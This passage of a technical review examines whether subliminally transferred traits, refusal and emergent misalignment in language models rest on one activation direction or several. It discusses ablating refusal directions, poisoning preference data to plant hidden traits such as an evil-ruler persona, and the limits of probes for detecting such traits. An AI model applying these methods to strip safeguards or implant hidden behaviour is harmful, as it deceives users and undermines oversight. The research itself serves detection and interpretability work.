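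Tuning also changed which traits transferred. In Blank and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, steering never produced "frog" or "rabbit", and neither preference transferred. Feng and colleagues obtained strong transfer of both at rank 1, though with only one training run for each animal and within a narrow range of learning rates. If these results hold up, failed steering no longer predicts failed transfer for these two animals. A single vector might not be enough to produce these preferences, or Blank and colleagues may not have found the right layer and strength. Testing the new students' own average change would be a good way to find out.

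### Weight rank and activation directions

The success of rank-1 students does not prove that the trait is a single direction. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and two matrices in each layer write to the residual stream. With one direction per matrix, a rank-1 student can add up to 56 different directions to the stream. Changes to the other matrices can also alter what each layer writes.

Conversely, a weight change of high rank can produce a single direction in the activations. For example, a rank-3 change might multiply the three entries of an activation by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and add the result to the residual stream. If the activation at the decisive token is always close to (1, 1, 1), the change always adds about (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which is one direction. Keeping only the largest multiplier would leave about (0.3, 0, 0), and the trait might disappear even though one steering vector could reproduce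 it.

Feng and colleagues ran this kind of test on their students by splitting each matrix's weight change into rank-1 terms and keeping only the largest. A rank-8 student of a teacher biased toward owls gave 99% owl answers with only the largest term in each matrix and 100% with the complete change. A fully fine-tuned student gave 2% owl answers with the largest term in each matrix, 19% with the eight largest and 86% with the complete change.

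When the researchers scaled up the eight largest terms to the size of the complete change, owl answers returned to 86%. These terms can produce the preference if they are strong enough, but at their actual size they explain only a small part of it. The *weight change* in the fully fine-tuned student is spread over many terms, but this experiment does not show whether the *activations* also need many directions.

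The measure of behaviour can also affect how many terms seem necessary. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a teacher answers in French if the prompt contains a female name. Keeping only the largest term in each matrix of the teacher's weight change preserved nearly all the French answers, but it took about three terms to preserve the difference in log-probability between French and English replies. Counting answers missed the contribution of the weaker terms because the model already chose French with the largest term alone.

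### Checks for a negative result

If a researcher removes the best single direction from a student and most of the behaviour remains, the experiment may have been weak. The checks below help to rule that out. They can't establish distributed encoding, which also requires evidence that several directions together have an effect that no single one has.

1. The student beats the reference model and the control student over several runs with separately generated data, and the result survives correction for the number of traits and models tested.
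2. The evaluation includes the system prompt and conversation format used in training. It measures probabilities and everyday answers as well as one-word replies.
3. The behavioural shift is large enough for an ablation test. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many answers, so a test of whether ablation removes half of a 10-point shift needs about 1,200 answers per model if the answers are independent.
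4. The search covers every layer, several token positions and a range of strengths. The researcher chooses the best setting on one set of prompts and tests it on another, and gives random vectors the same search for comparison.
5. The vectors tested include the student's own average change, measured in the training context. The researcher both adds it to the reference model and resets it in the student.
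6. The same search succeeds on a student of a steered teacher whose preference is about equally strong, without using the known vector or layer. If it misses a vector that is certainly there, its failure on other students means little.
7. The result comes with a confidence interval, preferably in log-odds. If a direction accounts for between 0% and 10% of the shift, it is not the main mechanism. If the interval runs from 0% to 80%, the experiment has not settled the question.

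## What can several weak directions carry that one direction cannot?

If the weak directions do no more than add up, they carry nothing that one direction cannot. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts the activations at one layer along several directions, and that each shift is the same for every prompt. Let *h*ᵣ(*x*) be the reference model's activation on prompt *x*, *h*ₛ(*x*) the student's, *u*₁ to *u*ₖ the directions, and *c*₁ to *c*ₖ the sizes of the shifts. Then

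*h*ₛ(*x*) = *h*ᵣ(*x*) + *c*₁*u*₁ + … + *c*ₖ*u*ₖ = *h*ᵣ(*x*) + *v*

where *v* is a single vector. Adding *v* to the reference model reproduces the student's activations at that layer exactly, and resetting the student's projection on *v* removes the whole shift. At one layer, "many weak directions" with additive effects are a single direction in another set of coordinates.

The sum can still be much easier to detect than its parts. Suppose a probe uses 100 coordinates to distinguish the student's activations from the reference model's. Each coordinate varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning has shifted each by 0.1. The best possible accuracy is Φ(*s*/2), where *s* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. For one coordinate, *s* is 0.1 and the accuracy is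 52%, barely better than guessing. The sum of all 100 coordinates shifts by 10 and has a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so *s* is 1 and the accuracy is 69%.

The gain is smaller if the coordinates vary together. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the standard deviation of the sum rises to 33 and the accuracy falls to 56%. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) uses the general formula *s*² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two average activations and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together.

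*LEACE* (2023) generalises the argument by proving that a linear classifier trained with any of the usual (convex) losses can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average activations. Removing all linear information about a yes-or-no label therefore means removing one direction, the difference between the two averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE, the erasure method based on this theorem, removes at most one direction for such a label.

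This also means a researcher can't count a trait's directions by counting successful probes. Suppose a trait shifts only the first of two coordinates, by 1, and both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.6), because it uses the second coordinate to subtract some of the noise in the first, and it reaches 73% accuracy. If the researcher removes the direction (1, −0.6), part of the shift remains, and a second classifier still reaches 58%. Two probes therefore succeed even though the trait shifts only one direction, and removing (1, 0) would have erased the whole shift.

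### Why a search can miss the sum

A researcher does not know *v* and has to estimate it from examples. Suppose they average *n* activations from each class, using different prompts for the two classes. If the activations have *d* dimensions and independent noise with standard deviation *σ* in each, the estimated difference is *v* plus an error whose squared length is about 2*dσ*²/*n*. For a true difference of length *L*, the cosine between the estimate and the truth is about

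*L* ÷ √(*L*² + 2*dσ*²/*n*)

With 4,096 dimensions, *L* = 1 and *σ* = 1, this gives:

| Samples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Accuracy along the estimate | Share of the shift removed by a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.24 | 55% | 6% |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 61% | 33% |
| 40,960 | 0.91 | 68% | 83% |
| Direction known exactly | 1 | 69% | 100% |

With 512 samples per class, the error is four times as long as the vector *v*. Resetting the student's projection on the estimate then removes only 6% of the shift, and a researcher might conclude that the rest of the trait lies in other directions. The error matters less when the researcher adds the estimate to the reference model, because the estimate contains the full *v* on average. But the estimate also contains the error, which may disrupt the model. If the researcher scales the estimate down to length 1, only about a quarter of *v*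 remains.

*Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models* (2026) gives a formula of the same form for the directions of greatest variance. The squared sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions depends on 1/(1 + SNR), where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to the number of samples.

Using the same prompts for both classes removes much of the noise. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses pairs of examples that share a question and differ only in the answer, such as "(A)" or "(B)", and averages the differences within pairs to get the steering vector. If the activations within a pair have a correlation of 0.99 in each coordinate, 512 pairs give a cosine of 0.93 instead of 0.24. If the shift is exactly the same for every prompt, one pair is enough. Blank and colleagues ran the student and the reference model on the same prompts, so this kind of noise should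 have had little effect on their student vector. It is a greater problem when a researcher compares different texts, such as a cat-loving teacher's lists with a neutral teacher's.

The direction found also depends on the estimation method. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares several methods in an idealised case where the true shift is known. The average difference in activations recovers the shift. The first principal component may not, because it captures whatever varies most, and a classifier's direction can be far from the true shift when there are few samples.

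Noise can also create a signal where none exists. In a simulation with 768 dimensions and 300 samples, Hai and Li made the two classes identical, so the true value of *s* was zero. The simple estimate was 3.24, which would imply an accuracy of 95%. They then used cross-fitting, which estimates the class difference separately on two halves of the data and combines the results so that their errors tend to cancel. This reduced the estimate to 0.50.

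### When a failed probe says little about the model

Hai and Li developed their theory for social biases, where researchers often train a probe to tell sentences such as "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor". In realistic text, many sentences contain no such marker. Let *α* be the share of texts that do. Hai and Li measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random text from one class than to a random text from the other. A value of 0.5 means guessing. If the noise is normal and the neutral texts lie halfway between the two classes, the highest possible AUC is

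AUC(*α*) = *α*² Φ(*s*/√2) + 2*α*(1 − *α*) Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − *α*)²/2

The three terms cover the cases where both texts in a pair have a marker, only one does, or neither does. In the last case, the probe performs at chance.

Hai and Li tested the formula on six language models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). When every text had a marker, the AUC rounded to 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When 30% had one, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, close to the theoretical limit of about 0.755. The models were the same, so the lower scores came from the mixture of texts.

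A probe can fail on a student for the same reason. Suppose again that fine-tuning affects only one token in 40, and that a researcher samples tokens at random. Then no classifier, including a nonlinear probe, can achieve an AUC above 0.525, however large the shift is at the affected token.

Hai and Li also calculate how large *α* must be for a test to detect the signal reliably. When the signal is weak, the threshold is about

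*α** = 2.05 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂) ÷ (*s*√*n*)

where *n* is the number of texts set aside for testing, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the significance level and the power. With a one-sided 5% level and 80% power, they are 1.64 and 0.84. For *s* = 1 and 300 texts, about 30% of the texts must have a marker. This assumes the best possible probe. In simulations, trained probes needed two to two and a half times as many marked texts. Below the threshold, a probe at chance is evidence of a weak test, not of an unbiased model.

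Another feature that varies along with the trait can also make a direction hard to read. Suppose *s* is 2 and the topic of the text moves activations along a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the trait direction. Suppose also that this movement has three times the standard deviation of the other noise. By Hai and Li's formulas, a probe along the trait direction has an AUC of 0.75, while a probe that corrects for the topic reaches 0.88. The best direction for steering may therefore be a poor one for reading, and the best direction for reading may be a poor one for steering.

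Curvature is another possible cause of failure. If activations lie on a sphere of radius 1, the straight-line distance between two groups is at most 2, however far apart they are along the surface. A nonlinear probe could in principle use the distance along the surface. But in Hai and Li's simulations, nonlinear probes recovered almost none of the lost accuracy when the noise pointed in all directions.

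The theory applies only loosely to subliminal learning. It covers attributes visible in the text, not preferences a model acquired in training, and it covers reading but not steering or ablation.

### How weak signals in training data add up

Training can accumulate signals that are too weak to see in any one example. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a general explanation based on a simple approximation. For a system prompt *s*, a user prompt *p* and a response *r*,

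log Pr[*r* | *p*, *s*] ≈ ⟨*φ*(*s*), *ψ*(*p*, *r*)⟩

where *φ*(*s*) is a vector for the system prompt, *ψ*(*p*, *r*) is a vector for the prompt and response together, and the brackets stand for the dot product. Earlier work found that vectors of about 10,000 dimensions capture much of the structure of these log-probabilities, as Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*.

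The effect of the system prompt "You really love owls" is the vector *v*(owl) = *φ*(owl prompt) − *φ*(∅), where ∅ is the empty system prompt. A training example favours the trait if the dot product of *v*(owl) and *ψ*(*p*, *r*) is positive, which means that the owl prompt makes the response more likely. A teacher with the owl prompt tends to write such responses, because the prompt's average effect on the log-probability of what the teacher writes cannot be negative. The theory assumes that fine-tuning leaves *ψ* almost unchanged and mainly moves *φ*(∅), in a direction influenced by the sum of the examples' vectors. The student then behaves somewhat as if it had the owl prompt.

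Suppose each example's vector has length 1, with a component of 0.01 along the owl direction and the rest random. In the sum of 100 examples, the owl component is 1 and the random part has a length of about 10, so the cosine with the owl direction is 0.10. In the sum of 10,000 examples, both parts are about 100, and the cosine is 0.71. Real examples also share features such as commas and three-digit numbers, which add up too and move the student in other ways.

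Aden-Ali and colleagues used this idea to create hidden effects in existing data. They started from a preference dataset, in which each prompt has a preferred response *r*⁺ and a rejected response *r*⁻, and scored each example by how much a system prompt favours the preferred response:

(log Pr[*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*] − log Pr[*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*]) − (log Pr[*r*⁺ | *p*] − log Pr[*r*⁻ | *p*])

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) uses a method called logit-linear selection. In its experiments, the researchers kept the highest-scoring tenth of a standard dataset and removed examples directly related to the target. Training on the rest could make a model mention a chosen animal, answer in a foreign language despite English-only training examples, or take on the persona of an evil ruler. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also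 reports that training on data selected this way strengthens the target trait more than training on a random subset.

A theorem supports the explanation, assuming the approximation and some further conditions hold. If a student nearly minimises the training loss on the selected examples, its changes in preference between responses correlate with those the system prompt would cause in the reference model. The theorem guarantees some fixed amount of correlation, but not a close match.

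The experiments do not fit the theory perfectly. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has a parameter *β* that controls how strongly the student is held to the reference model. Shetty mostly considers the limit as *β* approaches zero, but Feng and colleagues found that students barely acquired a preference for owls on one dataset when *β* was 0.02, and that raising it from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer. One possible reason is that a single pass through the data does not bring the student close to the minimum that the theorem requires.

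The theory also assumes that different models have similar *ψ* vectors. This assumption explains why the selected preference data work across model families, but not why number lists usually fail to transfer a trait between models with different starting weights. Perhaps the weak signals in number lists depend on parts of *ψ* that models do not share.

Although *v*(owl) is a single vector, the theory does not imply that the student has a single steering vector. *v*(owl) describes changes in the probabilities of whole responses. It has about 10,000 dimensions, while the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584. Many different internal changes could produce the same *v*(owl), including changes spread over several layers.

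### Shifts that cancel on average

The additive argument fails if the shift depends on the input. Suppose fine-tuning shifts activations by +*u* on half the prompts and by −*u* on the other half, and later layers turn both shifts into a preference for owls. The shifts cancel in a steering vector built from averages, but they still lie along one direction. Resetting the projection on *u* would remove the preference, and the first principal component of the individual shifts would lie along *u*, because that is the direction in which they vary.

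A single direction is not enough if the shifts point in many different directions. Suppose that each shift has length 1 and that the cosine between two shifts averages 0.04. The average of many such shifts then has a length of √0.04 = 0.2. Its cosine with a typical shift is also about 0.2, so resetting the projection onto this average removes about 4% of that shift's squared length. Researchers can measure the average cosine between shifts from different prompts before they try steering.

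In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied the reliability of steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about the model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that one straight direction approximates the other behaviours poorly. That is plausible, but noise in the activation differences would also make their directions less similar. The study did not involve subliminal learning.

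A test on the whole dataset can also miss information when two groups of inputs shift in opposite directions. He and colleagues used LEACE to remove one attribute from the internal representations of images while keeping another usable. Across four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as facial attributes in photographs, the removed attribute could still be read within groups of images that had the same value of the other attribute. A similar test on a language model would measure the student's shift separately for different kinds of prompt, such as those with and without a female name.

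### Effects split over layers and positions

The sum *v* describes one layer at one token position. If a trait depends on small changes at many layers, removing any one of them may have almost no visible effect. Suppose each of 28 layers raises the log-odds of the answer "owl" by 0.1. Together they add 2.8, which raises the probability from 1% to 14.2%. Without one layer's contribution, it would be 13.1%. By the earlier formula for independent answers, a researcher would need about 13,000 answers per model to reliably detect the difference between 14.2% and 13.1%.

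However, the layers all write to the same residual stream. If their contributions simply add up, a reset after the last layer removes them all. A reset at layer 10 removes only what the first ten layers added, and the other 18 then add their own. Resetting the projection in every layer, as Blank and colleagues did in Qwen, also removes these later contributions.

A signal can be split over token positions in a similar way. Forty tokens might each hold a fortieth of the signal until attention combines the parts at the last token of the prompt. Before that step, removing the signal from one token has little effect. Afterwards, the signal may again be a single vector. Splitting an effect over layers or positions therefore hides it mainly from tests run at the wrong layer or position. Experiments are needed to find out how often models do this with real behaviours.

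### Products of two features

Linear probes can miss a behaviour that depends on the product of two features, even at the right layer and position. Let *a* and *b* be independent features of an activation, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the student shows the trait when *ab* = 1 and not when *ab* = −1.

| *a* | *b* | *ab* | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes |
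| +1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | No |

*a* and *b* each average zero whether or not the trait is present. The theorem in *LEACE* therefore implies that a standard linear probe on these two features does no better than a constant guess. A hand-made rule that answers "yes" only when *a* and *b* are both +1 would be right in three of four cases, but ordinary training by logistic regression sets both weights to zero.

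Steering does not reveal the trait either. If a researcher adds a constant *c* to *a*, the product becomes (*a* + *c*)*b* = *ab* + *cb*. The term *cb* is positive on half the prompts and negative on the other half, so it averages to zero. The trait may become stronger on some prompts and weaker on others, but its overall frequency does not change. Adding a constant to *b* has the same result.

Ablation can reveal it, but only if the researcher looks at individual prompts. Setting *a* to zero makes the product zero for every prompt, so the product no longer determines when the model shows the trait. If the model then shows the trait at random half of the time, the overall frequency stays at 50%.

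The interaction is completely hidden only when *b* is +1 and −1 equally often. If *b* is +1 on 60% of prompts, its average is 0.2, and adding 1 to *a* raises the average product by 0.2. A real interaction would therefore often produce a weak linear effect, which a researcher could mistake for a small additive one. To distinguish the two, the researcher would need to change both features together as well as separately.

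He and colleagues give an example in which a representation contains only the product *ab*. No classifier of any kind can infer *a* from it, because *ab* is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever *a* is. Anyone who also knows *b* can recover *a* exactly.

### What must appear at the last layer

A bias in the next token cannot stay hidden all the way to the output. Let *h* be the final activation at the answer position, after the model's last normalisation step, and let *U*(C) and *U*(A) be the unembedding rows for two answer letters. Then

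ln(*p*(C) / *p*(A)) = (*U*(C) − *U*(A)) · *h*

If the unembedding does not change, the odds of C against A can change only if *h* moves along *U*(C) − *U*(A). For example, if fine-tuning raises the probability of C from 25% to 35% on some question, while A, B and D each fall from 25% to 21.7%, the dot product of *h* with *U*(C) − *U*(A) must have risen by ln(35/21.7) = 0.48, whatever happened in earlier layers.

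This argument has two qualifications. First, the normalisation step rescales the residual stream according to its overall length, so a change before that step at right angles to the relevant direction can still alter the odds by changing the vector's length. Second, training may also change the unembedding, which can favour C without any movement of *h*. This cannot have happened in Feng and colleagues' LoRA students, because their training changed only the attention and feed-forward matrices. In fully fine-tuned students, researchers have to check the unembedding as well.

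Even at the last layer, averaging log-odds over prompts can hide a change in the output probability. Suppose the log-odds of "owl" rise by 3 on half of the prompts and fall by 3 on the other half, starting from a probability of 1%. The average change in log-odds is zero, but the average probability rises to 8.5%, because the increase from 1% to 17% is much larger than the decrease from 1% to 0.05%. The individual shifts still have components along the same known direction, so a researcher who examines the prompts one by one will find them.

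Every next-token bias has such a direction at the end of the model, so the late-layer direction for the letter bias in Qwen2.5-7B is compatible with several different causes in earlier layers. In the product example, a feed-forward block could compute *ab* and add the result to the residual stream along *U*(C) − *U*(A). A single direction would then carry the whole bias after that block, even though a linear probe for the bias would do no better than guessing before it.

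## Do models spread one behaviour over several directions or layers?

Researchers have studied refusal, gender bias and emergent misalignment for longer than subliminal traits, and often with stronger interventions. Refusal, in which a chat model declines certain requests, became the standard example of a behaviour controlled by one direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Ablating this direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

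Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did not rely on averages. They used gradient descent to search for any direction that controls refusal in both ways and has little effect on other answers. They then looked for several directions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, all at right angles, such that every combination

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with no *λ* below zero

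also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Five is not an exact count, because the weakest of 256 directions drawn from each cone had less and less effect as the dimension rose, especially in smaller models.

### Enough alone or needed together

Ablating any one direction in these cones reduces refusal and adding any one induces it, so the directions are neither backups for one another nor parts that work only together.

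This pattern would appear if a later layer added up the projections on *b*₁ and *b*₂, and the model refused when the total exceeded 1.5. A harmful request with projections (1, 1) gives a total of 2, so the model refuses. Ablating either direction lowers the total to 1, and the model answers. A harmless request gives (0, 0), and adding 2 along either direction makes the model refuse. Both directions pass the ablation and addition tests, even though the later layer reads only the direction halfway between them. A cone of effective directions can therefore surround a single direction that the model uses.

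Wollschläger and colleagues also found that directions at right angles often do not work independently. Ablating either the averaged direction or a new direction at right angles to it weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set the stricter condition that ablating one direction must leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still controlled refusal, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as more of these directions were ablated together, and with four or more it exceeded the effect of ablating the averaged direction alone. Ablating several averaged directions from different layers brought no such gain.

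This is good evidence that the averaged direction misses part of what controls refusal, but weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. In the toy example, ablating *b*₁ leaves the projection on *b*₂ unchanged, and the effects of the two ablations add up, even though a single later step uses both. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions towards the same target answers, and acknowledge that this may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

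### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more than 90% of requests, harmful and harmless alike. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Some directions produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced warnings about harm or illegality.

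Braun similarly found that, for other behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, seven types of prompt gave steering vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Finding several vectors that each induce a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model uses several directions to produce it.

Ablation separated Joad and colleagues' directions more clearly. On a mixed set of requests that Gemma had refused, ablating each of the 11 directions removed 0% to 14% of the refusals, while ablating a single direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 81%. The mixed direction removed 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama, also more than any individual direction. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core plus parts specific to each kind. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, similarly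 showed some features that recurred across all 11 kinds and many others that appeared in only one or a few.

The 81% is also strong evidence for one dominant direction. A researcher who had tested only the 11 individual directions in Gemma would have concluded that no single direction accounts for refusal, when the problem was the choice of examples. Noise may also have contributed, because each direction came from only 32 prompts per class. The paper also reports that ablating the safety direction ended most safety refusals but left 30–50% of the other kinds. This result is harder to interpret, because ablating the same direction removed only 1.8% of refusals on Gemma's mixed set.

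Refusal also involves different directions at different stages. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the request and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A model can still represent a request as harmful when its refusal has been suppressed. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a signal, and that features specific to each type emerge sharply in the final layers. A behaviour can thus depend on several directions in sequence, but mainly on one at each stage.

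### Gender bias after removing one direction

The idea of removing a bias by removing a direction comes from work on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. According to Hai and Li, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that gender associations in these vectors are roughly linear. They built a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he" and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse".

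Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that much of the bias was still recoverable after the removal. Words with the same stereotype still lay close together. A non-linear classifier could tell words previously biased towards men from those previously biased towards women with about 89% accuracy, down from 98% beforehand.

This does not show that the bias needed several directions. Suppose "she" and "he" differ only in the first of two coordinates, while stereotypically female occupations average (1, 1) and male ones (−1, −1). Removing the first coordinate leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a classifier can easily separate. Removing the single direction from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) would have eliminated the whole difference between the averages, but comparing the pronouns does not reveal that direction.

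Later methods removed more. In repeated projection, researchers train a linear classifier, remove the direction it uses, and repeat until no linear classifier can recover the attribute. *LEACE* then gave a formula that erases all the information about the attribute that a linear classifier could use, in one step. Neither method is guaranteed to stop non-linear classifiers. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) blocked a chosen type of non-linear classifier, but other types still recovered the attribute.

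### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. It resembles subliminal learning more than refusal does, because it comes from a short fine-tuning run and misaligned teacher models can pass it on through lists of numbers.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained on different harmful datasets develop very similar misalignment directions, mostly with cosines above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this holds for some datasets but not for others:

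| Model | Training data of the two fine-tuned versions | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

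The format of the data affects the direction. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Ablating that model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Since the two directions hardly overlap, the increase needs a separate explanation. The insecure-code direction might help restrain harmful answers, or ablating it might disturb the model more generally. Ablating a random direction would be a useful comparison.

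These results are evidence against one direction shared by all misaligned models, but each model could still have a single direction of its own. The medical model's direction accounted for about 71% of its misaligned answers. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower effect, in which advice that suits one context reappears in another where it is harmful. For each of three areas (gender equality, privacy and physical safety), it isolates the harmful tendency as one vector at one layer. Training that affected one area mostly had little effect on the other two.

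Part of the variety may arise because the label "misalignment" covers several different behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. The study measured only behaviour, so it provides no direct evidence about activations.

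Studies with sparse autoencoders also find that several features can induce misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a "toxic persona" feature was the most effective for steering a model towards misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), 20% of the candidate features induced misalignment, all of them in middle layers, and the three strongest features in Gemma 2 each produced a different form. But the features that fine-tuning had changed most were not the most effective for steering, so a feature can induce misalignment without the fine-tuned model necessarily using it.

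Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested several directions together in Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf compared the model's activations on identical text under system prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. This gave a subspace of four directions for each of four subject areas. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and random subspaces score about 0.0008.

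Adding a vector from this structure to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. When an already misaligned model was writing its answers, projecting the structure out at three layers removed only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The rest might depend on other directions, or the intervention might have been too weak, and we can't determine which from Nadaf's experiment. Projecting the structure out during all of fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. The controls were random subspaces, not the best single direction, so these results are no evidence that the model needs all the directions.

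### Several heads writing to one direction

A behaviour can depend on many parts of a network and still use one direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced how such a direction arises in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel to move information between tokens. Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction.

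Three heads, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, were among the top five in all three fine-tuned models. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
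| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The rates come from only nine prompts with 16 answers each, but the effect is large for finance and sports. Copying all five heads into the original model at once reproduced about 22%, 48% and 52% of the shift in cosine at layer 23, so other parts of the network must supply the rest. In this study, several heads in several layers contribute to one direction, but the researchers could not have found other directions because they ranked heads only by their contribution to this one.

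The effect of adding a direction also depends on the layer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports almost no effect from adding its vectors at layers 24 and 25 of Qwen3.5-27B.

### The rank bottleneck in subliminal learning

The most direct evidence on transferred traits comes from Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They start from the small digit classifier in which the student copies only the teacher's meaningless outputs. Let *W*₁ be the final weights for the digit scores and *W*₂ those for the meaningless outputs. Let *K* be a matrix that measures how far weight changes that alter the last hidden layer on a noise image also alter it on a digit. If teacher and student each take one small step from the same weights, the student's digit scores change by about

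Δ*z* = −*c* *MM*ᵀ*g*, where *M* = *W*₁*KW*₂ᵀ

Here *g* is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the digit scores, and *c* is a positive constant. The product of *g* and Δ*z* is −*c* times the squared length of *M*ᵀ*g*. This is never positive, so to a first approximation the step cannot increase the teacher's loss. Cloud and colleagues' theorem reaches the same conclusion, but the formula also shows that the effect passes through the layers that both sets of outputs share.

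The rank of *MM*ᵀ cannot exceed the number of meaningless outputs. With only one such output, a step can move the digit scores along only one direction. Li, Ying and colleagues call this limit a rank bottleneck. In their experiments, the student's accuracy rose sharply as they increased the number of meaningless outputs from 1 to 10, then levelled off. The limit applies to one step on one image, but *K* differs between images, so many steps together can move the scores along more directions than there are outputs.

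They then tested a similar bottleneck in Qwen2.5-7B, with a teacher whose system prompt told it to love cats. They trained the student to match the teacher's last-layer hidden state on number lists, rather than the teacher's words, and only on *k* of the 3,584 coordinates, which they chose at random and kept fixed. The teacher named cats in 90.1% of answers, and an unbiased model did so in about 3%. The student reached about 88% with 500 coordinates, 50–63% with two to five, and about 6% with one. These are averages over two random seeds.

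The trait is not confined to a few coordinates, because a random choice of five out of 3,584 would almost always miss them. But a coordinate is one entry of the vector, and a single direction can have a component in every entry. Suppose the teacher's shift in a four-dimensional model is (1, 1, 1, 1), which lies along one direction. If the student's weights let it move only along that direction, matching the first coordinate alone produces the whole shift. If we rotate the axes so that the shift becomes (2, 0, 0, 0), it still lies along one direction, but a student that sees only the last three coordinates learns nothing.

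The researchers conclude that the signal is broadly distributed but low-dimensional. The experiment supports the claim that the signal is distributed across coordinates, but it does not establish that the signal is low-dimensional. The student receives each chosen coordinate at every token of 3,000 number lists, so even two coordinates provide many thousands of values. The hidden layers could use several directions to produce those values, and *k* does not limit how many.

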